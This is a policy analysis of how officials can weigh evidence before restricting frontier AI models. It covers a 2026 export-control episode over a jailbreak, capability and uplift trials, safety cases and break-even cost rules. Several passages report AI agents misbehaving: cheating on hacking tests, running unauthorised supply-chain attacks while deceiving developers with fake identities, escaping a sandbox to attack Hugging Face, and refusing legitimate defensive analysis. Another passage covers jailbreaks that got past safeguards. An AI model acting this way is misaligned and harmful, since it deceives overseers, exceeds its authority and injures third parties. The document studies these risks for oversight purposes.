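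Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because every model has such weaknesses. That is true if any narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Under that rule, a jailbreak of a weaker model would not lead to a recall, so Anthropic's warning was overstated in June, though it would become more accurate as competitors caught up. Other developers also could not safely plan around a rule that an anonymous official had given to a reporter.

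Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways to decide which models need controls. The first is to control models that give an adversary more than he can already get elsewhere, and the second is to control any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's argument relied on the first. Hoefer thinks the second deserves more respect than its critics give it, because a capability may spread while a government waits for proof that it is new. This is a good reason to act early on published weights, but a weaker one for a hosted model like Fable 5.

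### The is-informed letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for exports the general rules would otherwise allow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control office, administers these rules. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from sending chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. They often precede a public rule.

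*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes the two provisions that the letter relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second provision, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. This regulation requires officials to predict harm. They have to judge that diversion is likely or serious enough to be unacceptable, but they do not have to wait for it to happen.

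Mayer Brown calls several parts of the order new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered only model weights. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the customer never receives a copy. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

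The order was also far broader than the danger it named. The regulation covers military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. A Canadian nurse working in Ohio on a visa would have needed a licence, just as a Russian intelligence officer would. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing diversion, but it found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

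Officials may have made the restriction this broad because a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would have been easy to evade. Customers can act for someone else or lie about where they live. But this also makes any nationality rule hard to apply to an internet service, which is why the restriction on foreigners shut down access for Americans too.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

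The instrument required officials to explain very little. According to Bloomberg (2026), the letter applied "until further notice" and gave no basis for the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick for one. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the test for lifting it, and any comparison with models that remained on sale. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

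Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. He also said that is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get. This is the clearest official account on the record, but Kessler did not say what CAISI had found before the letter went out.

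### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff spent the next two weeks meeting officials in Washington. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. His letter removed the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed restricted.

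On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. The controls were in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public was without Fable 5 for nearly 19 days, or 20 if both 12 June and 1 July are counted as full days. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 had been without it for about 14 days.

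According to the withdrawal letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These promises are broad, and in the quoted passage Lutnick did not say how to judge whether Anthropic had kept them. The promise about future releases probably matters most, since it gives officials a say in models that did not exist when they issued the order.

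*Redeploying Fable 5* sets out Anthropic's own, more detailed commitments. Anthropic would give designated government partners early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to those models' safeguards, and its staff would work alongside the partners during testing. The company would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, contribute computing power and staff to joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials and Anthropic had no such shared scale on 12 June, which is partly why one side could call the same jailbreak minor while the other called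 it a national security threat.

Anthropic also changed the model's safeguards. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspect ones. Anthropic says this stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old safeguards did. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

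Anthropic's claim that CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong could embarrass the government. It would mean that the body Kessler named as responsible for assessing risk thought highly of the product his bureau had restricted. But Anthropic reported CAISI's view in its own announcement and did not give the tests or the results. CAISI could also have thought the safeguards were strong compared with those of other models but still too weak for a model this capable.

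### Which parts of the prediction anyone checked

The prediction behind the order can be split into a chain of steps, like the one in the hospital example. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users might obtain the models, but he only implied the harm they would then do.

| Link | Who checked it, and when | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model can do serious hacking | Anthropic, before release | Both sides agree that it can |
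| Someone can get past Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon by 11 June; reportedly the NSA by 12 June; Anthropic and CAISI by 30 June | One jailbreak worked, but the sides dispute how much it opened |
| A hostile intelligence service gets access and uses it | No public check | Only unconfirmed reports |
| Its attacks succeed | No public check | Nothing either way |
| It could not have done the same with other tools | Anthropic, from 12 June | Other models matched the reported findings, in Anthropic's own tests |

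The officials' "proof" therefore concerned one link. In the hospital example, proving that someone can bypass the safeguards would raise the second probability from 0.5 to 1, which would double the total from about 0.7% to 1.35%. That doubling assumes the jailbreak gives an attacker everything the model can do. If it gives him only what other models already offer, the last probability should fall sharply. If that probability fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the total would be about 0.14%, well below the original 0.7%, even with the second probability at 1.

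Nobody has publicly confirmed the third link. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. He had one source, who did not identify the group or explain how it got access. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. If the government has classified evidence, the order looks much more reasonable. Without it, an outsider should give the report only a little weight.

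The scope of the order suggests that officials were worried about more than Amazon's report. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who already had fewer safeguards to get past. Fear that a partner would pass on its access is a better reason, and it fits both the earlier dispute over the Korean company and the return of Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. If that was the main concern, Amazon's findings were largely irrelevant to it, and the new classifier did not address it.

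On the first night, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). This was another reason for the suspension, and it concerns the fourth link. It is a sensible reason for a short delay, because officials can list the systems they need to repair and set a date for finishing. They did not publish such a list, so nobody outside the government can tell whether they finished the repairs by 30 June.

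### What the reversal can show

The government lifted the order after 18 days, but that does not show the order was wrong. Fable 5 came back with a new safeguard, and officials may have used the time to repair their own systems. The order also has to be judged on what officials knew on 12 June. If a trusted company reports a way around a dangerous model's safeguards, officials can reasonably want the model paused until they understand the report, even if the problem later proves minor.

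The settlement does not show that the order was right. Anthropic blocked the jailbreak and made promises, but a company whose main products are offline will agree to a lot whether or not the original fear was justified. The absence of a known attack by a foreign service during the suspension doesn't show whether the fear was justified either.

Fable 5 went back on sale to users around the world, and none of the three undertakings in Lutnick's letter limits access by nationality. So by 30 June, officials either no longer thought that foreign access in general was an unacceptable risk or were willing to accept it in exchange for Anthropic's cooperation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that the role of the alleged China link, and of competitive pressure, remains unclear. Whatever role they played, it is hard to see why every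 foreigner had to lose access on 12 June if a repaired classifier and some general promises were enough to restore it.

The public evidence could justify a brief pause of Fable 5, but it does not justify the worldwide order covering both models. Classified evidence could change that judgement. But at least one important question had not been tested when the letter went out, although it could have been. Anthropic says it had established by that evening that other public models could do what Amazon's report described. CAISI already worked with the major developers, and officials could have asked it to run the same comparison before they imposed the order or in the first days afterwards. If they did, they have not published the result.

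## What evidence can support a prediction before release

Before deciding, a reviewer can draw on tests of the model, attacks on its safeguards, trials with human users, records of past incidents and expert forecasts. The developer may also submit a written argument that the model is safe enough to release. Each of these is evidence about only some of the steps from capability to harm.

### Tests of what the model can do

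In a capability test, testers give the model a task that resembles part of the feared harm and count how often it succeeds. The result is evidence about the first link, whether the model has the capability. Some of the most informative public hacking tests of 2026 came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and gives models a target to reach inside them.

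In April, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

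AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The difference from Sol is far too large to be luck, but 12 successes in 12 attempts don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

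Several of AISI's test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

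Other conditions probably made the scores too low. AISI says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Success in a capability test therefore shows that the model can do the task under the stated conditions, but a failure doesn't show that a newer version, or the same one with better tools or a bigger budget, would also fail. In April, Mythos Preview failed a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. A reviewer who had approved the newer version because of the April failure would have been relying on a result that no longer held.

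Test results also depend on the target. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of "hard" challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, because the targets were different. The claim that a model "can hack hardened systems" is therefore too loose for a reviewer to rely on unless it names the kind of system.

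All five frontier models in one AISI study tried to cheat on hacking tests by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder. If testers count a shortcut as a success, the score overstates the skill they meant to measure, although finding a forbidden shortcut is arguably a hacking skill itself. Reviewers should therefore ask for test transcripts as well as scores.

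Most capability tests measure what a model does when instructed, but before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI also studied what it would do without being told. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unauthorised supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI ran the tests in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope,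 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

This evidence concerns a different chain of events from the hospital example, because the model itself is the attacker and no criminal has to jailbreak it or decide to use it. The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. AISI's main worry about its result was that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. By contrast, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Astra received fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol, 34 against 73, in OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 tasks. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI simulated its staff's everyday coding work, while AISI drew on what had gone wrong in earlier incidents. A model may well behave better than its predecessor in most work but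 worse in the situations that most concern reviewers.

### Attacks on the safeguards

Safeguard tests address the second link, whether someone can get the model to help with something it should refuse. The developer or an outside team attacks the safeguards as a criminal would. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks. Finding a jailbreak proves that one exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there are none.

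Suppose that attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest value compatible with the failures at 95% confidence. That value is close to 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

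Even this bound overstates how well the safeguards work, because jailbreaking violates both assumptions. A thousand variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, so together they may provide little more evidence than one trial. The chance of success also isn't constant, since a good attacker studies each failure before choosing what to try next. People who attack the model after release may also have an idea that none of the testers had. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone who copies it will succeed nearly every time, however rarely earlier attacks worked. Thousands of hours of failed attacks are therefore some evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, but nobody can convert those hours into a probability that no universal jailbreak exists.

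CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows that trying one more idea can overturn testers' conclusion that a flaw is harmless. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in the product and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers later combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

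Safeguard tests are more useful for measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes. A reviewer can ask how long a skilled team with a stated level of access took to find its first serious jailbreak, and whether another model took longer to jailbreak under the same conditions. A developer can also show that a repair stops a known technique. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier is this kind of result, and it applies only to the technique that Amazon found.

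### Trials with people

A model may score well on tests without being much use to a criminal. The last link in the hospital example was whether the harm would have happened anyway, and the most direct evidence on that comes from uplift trials. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what other available tools provide. To measure it, researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare what they manage to do.

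*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 77 of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, both groups tried to teach themselves tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to pick. The developers' safety classifiers were turned off.

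Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that AI gives no uplift. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters and also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

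The interval is this wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the 55.3% who succeeded without AI. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered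 in advance. Still, the upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with the claim that mid-2025 models made a typical novice five times as likely to succeed.

AI helped novices much more in a trial done on a computer than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The study had only 57 participants, some of whom had experience testing AI models. The difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Answering a hard virology question takes knowledge, which a model can supply in text, while keeping cells alive for weeks also takes manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants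 had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which is evidence about the second link.

A reviewer can't order a trial like this during a 30-day review, because the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The paper came out six months after that work ended, and by then the developers had replaced most of the models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can now carry out some biological design work themselves, an option the novices in the trial did not have. To keep evidence current, governments could run trials continuously and use the latest result as a baseline for each new model. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may benefit more or less from a model than novices do.

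### Incidents

Incidents are the only evidence from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. The agents reached Hugging Face's production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

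AISI had already shown that models could take over an undefended simulated network. In the Hugging Face attack, models got out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test them, and broke into the live systems of a company that nobody had told them to attack. This establishes the first link for those models and the fourth link for one target. The models also cooperated on a scale that testers cannot see if they run each agent separately.

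The attack is weaker evidence about the risk of a release, because the agents were taking part in a hacking test. Nobody had to get past the safeguards that a customer would face, and no criminal had to decide to use the agents. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved, so the incident is only indirect evidence about Astra. It does show that predicted harm can occur before release, inside the developer's laboratory, where refusing the release would not prevent it.

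Incident reports rarely include the total number of runs, so a reviewer who knows that agents attacked one company can't tell whether this happens in one run out of ten or one in ten million. An incident at AISI is more informative because the total is known. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rate of 10 in 122 is specific to the setup. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and had switched off the cyber classifiers, and OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. He may be right, but many customers will also give an agent internet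 access and vague instructions.

Reviewers also hear only about incidents that someone has noticed and disclosed. In 2026 the British government was considering how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected in an ITPro report that a reporting duty might fall on victims but not on AI companies. Her objection matters for evidence as well as fairness, because a hospital can report that someone attacked it but usually can't tell which model the attacker used.

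### Forecasts by experts

No test can show whether a capable criminal will try an attack next year, so a reviewer has to ask people for estimates, and the way of asking affects the answers. In a structured elicitation, the organiser first words the question so that everyone will later agree on whether the event happened. Each expert then privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, with reasons. The experts read one another's answers without names attached, discuss why they differ, and revise their own answers in private. The organiser combines the final figures, usually with an average or a median. The private rounds stop the most senior person from setting everyone's answer, and the discussion brings out facts that only one expert knew. Some organisers also ask questions whose answers they already know and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

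The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose three people forecast whether outsiders will publish a jailbreak within a month of each of five releases, and outsiders do so for four of them.

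| Forecaster | Probability given each time | Score for each of the four events | Score for the one non-event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Cal | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ana does best because she had the right level of confidence. Ben was on the correct side as often as she was, but he does worse because he claimed certainty. Five forecasts are too few to show real skill, though fifty would begin to.

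The arithmetic in the hospital example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about rare disasters. One expert might estimate the total probability at 0.7% and another at 1.35%. If no attack happens, their scores are about 0.00005 and 0.00018, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what models will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's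 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February, and that the next models beat that trend too. But some forecasts have been roughly right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites researchers who correctly predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to roughly 87% in a year.

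Forecasters overestimated uplift in the one good test of such predictions. Before the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the core sequence. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, so the trial did not find the predicted benefit. One trial can't establish a general bias, but so far the record supports raising estimates of capability, but not estimates of what people will manage to do with AI.

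OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the best-known early forecast of harm from a language model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not publish the full version of GPT-2, which was unusually good at writing fluent text for its time, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as a false alarm. The fear about that particular model was probably exaggerated, since GPT-2 was feeble by later standards and no disaster followed its release. But nobody can score the original warning, because OpenAI said only that misuse was possible, not how likely it was, how much harm it would do or when. The episode is also a poor guide to models that can break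 into computer networks, and one exaggerated warning is little evidence of how accurate such warnings are.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil rigs have long required safety cases. The operator starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. For a hosted AI model, the main claim might be that a year of public access will not noticeably raise the risk of a serious attack on a hospital. The developer could support this claim by showing that the model can't carry out such an attack. If the model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards stop nearly everyone who tries, that its monitoring catches the rest quickly, and that it can close their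 accounts before they finish.

A safety case requires the developer to explain what its evidence is meant to show. It adds no new evidence, but a reviewer can check much of this explanation in a few weeks. The reviewer can check whether the testers used the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, that the public will get, and whether the claim covers the form of release the developer is asking for. For example, an argument that relies on closing accounts fails if the developer later publishes the weights. The reviewer can also rerun a few of the tests, starting with those the argument depends on most, and ask what finding would make the developer withdraw the case, so that both sides know what to watch for after release.

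The danger with a safety case is that the developer decides on the conclusion first and writes the argument afterwards. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long, and had treated the task as paperwork. AI developers are under more commercial pressure than the Nimrod's engineers were, and have much less experience of how their products fail.

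Someone who did not produce the evidence should check it for gaps. California's frontier AI law divides the work in a similar way, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. Verification depends on staff who can rerun tests, and CAISI's small budget would let it do this for only a few claims in each case.

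### Which evidence to trust, and when to ask for more

The table ranks evidence by how conclusive it can be. The times are rough estimates and assume the reviewer already has access to the model.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can settle | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A real or demonstrated attack, with records that others can check | That the technical steps are possible | Days to weeks |
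| The same test run on several models | Whether this model does something the others can't | Days to weeks |
| A randomised trial with users | A likely range of uplift for those users, tasks and models | Months |
| A failed test or a fruitless search for jailbreaks | That the methods tried did not work under the stated conditions | Days to weeks |
| Forecasts by people with a scored record on similar questions | Nothing, but they give the best estimate for links that no test reaches | Weeks |
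| Forecasts by people without such a record | Nothing | Days |

Comparisons rank above uplift trials mainly because a reviewer can finish a comparison in time. The reviewer would learn more about real users from a well-run trial with enough participants. A safety case has no row because it is only as good as the weakest piece of evidence its argument requires.

When evidence is limited, a reviewer should first ask which result would change the decision, rather than request more of the same kind of evidence. In the hospital example, confirming that the model has the capability would barely change the total. Checking whether other public models give the same help could move the last link from 0.5 down to 0.05 or up to 1, which would put the total anywhere from 0.07% to 1.35%. If the reviewer has time for only one test, it should run that comparison.

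Thin evidence should lead to more testing when a plausible result would change the decision and the test can finish by a date fixed in advance. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra met both conditions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary tests, it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of its risk scale, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI kept testing. By 1 September, it had seen Astra build a complete attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. This took 25 days, within the 30 that the June executive order allows. OpenAI reported this itself, but the finding is against its commercial interest, and an outside tester could repeat the demonstration.

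If no available test could change the decision, the reviewer has to rely on the forecast it has and say openly that it is a forecast. This is usually the case when the uncertainty is about what attackers will choose to do.

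## Weighing an uncertain harm against the cost of restriction

A reviewer who acts on a forecast can err by approving a model whose release causes serious harm, or by blocking one whose release would not have. Even careful reviewers will sometimes make both errors, because a reasonable decision can still turn out to be wrong. Stricter review makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, so reviewers need some idea of how bad each one would be.

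### What each error costs

The harm from wrongly releasing a model falls mainly on people who had no say in the decision. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network, patients may die, surgeons will cancel operations, and the hospital may spend months rebuilding its systems. Other criminals may then copy the attack.

Wrongly blocking a model costs the developer sales and keeps customers from using the model. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, warns that uncertainty about the government's standards can disrupt businesses worldwide that rely on these products. He also notes that Fable 5 returned with guardrails that make it fall back on weaker models more often. These are real drawbacks, although Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is sceptical of most regulation.

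Some of the lost uses are defensive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The commercial models they tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the staff did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. The providers' own safeguards caused these refusals, and nobody has measured how often this happens. But a government that requires stricter filters as a condition of release should expect more such refusals.

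People who can't use a restricted model may also switch to something worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives an example from American rules on arsenic in drinking water in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and their customers then dug private wells that contained even more arsenic. Similarly, a business that loses access to a monitored model may download one whose safeguards anyone can remove.

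A restriction also achieves less when attackers can use a substitute. Commey cites AISI's finding that leading open-weight models perform about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that some attackers would not have to wait long for a substitute, though we can't infer from it how long a particular attacker would wait.

Commey mainly argues that withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital's IT department probably can't. In one of his examples, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders 50%. If the model is equally useful to both sides, releasing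 it would then add more to what defenders can do. This result depends on the waiting times, which are illustrative. In another example, defenders find substitutes much faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. In both examples, casual criminals gain nearly the full benefit of a release because they have few other routes. A reviewer therefore has to ask which attackers a restriction would delay.

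Officials may fear wrongly approving a model more than wrongly blocking one. If criminals use an approved model against a hospital, everyone will know whom to blame, but nobody can identify the patients who suffered because officials blocked a model that would have helped the hospital repair its software. Sunstein describes the same problem with medicines, where a very cautious regulator protects people from bad drugs but others die while waiting for good ones. Lobbying by developers pushes officials toward approval, so it is hard to say which error they will make more often.

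### The break-even rule

A reviewer can compare the two errors by asking how likely the harm would have to be for the restriction to be worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that release leads to the harm and that the restriction would have prevented it, *L* the loss averted, and *C* the cost of the restriction. On average, the restriction is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than the break-even probability, *C*/*L*.

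Suppose that keeping a model off the market for a year would cost $100 million, and that the attack on the hospital network would cause a loss of $10 billion, including a value for lives lost. The break-even probability is 1%. The probability of the attack, from the chain of links used earlier, is 0.675%, so the expected loss is $67.5 million. This is less than the cost of restriction, so the reviewer should allow the release. But if the attack's chance of beating the hospital's defences is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability rises to 1.35% and the expected loss to $135 million, and the reviewer should restrict the model.

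The decision depends on whether that one link is above or below about 0.15, which no test before release can settle.

The untestable link matters less when the cost of restriction is much higher or lower:

| Cost of restriction | Break-even probability | Decision at 0.675% | Decision at 1.35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% | Restrict | Restrict |
| $100 million | 1% | Release | Restrict |
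| $1 billion | 10% | Release | Release |

At $10 million or $1 billion, experts can disagree about the hospital's defences and still agree on what to do. The main practical use of break-even analysis is to show the reviewer which disagreements affect the decision. The reviewer can then say openly that the decision depends on a guess about a particular link.

Under this rule, a restriction can be right even though the harm will probably never happen. If the break-even probability is 1% and the true probability is 2%, the reviewer should restrict, although 98 out of 100 such restrictions will prove unnecessary. To show that the reviewer was wrong, critics would need evidence that the harm was less likely or the restrictions more costly than the reviewer thought, and those 98 cases alone are not such evidence.

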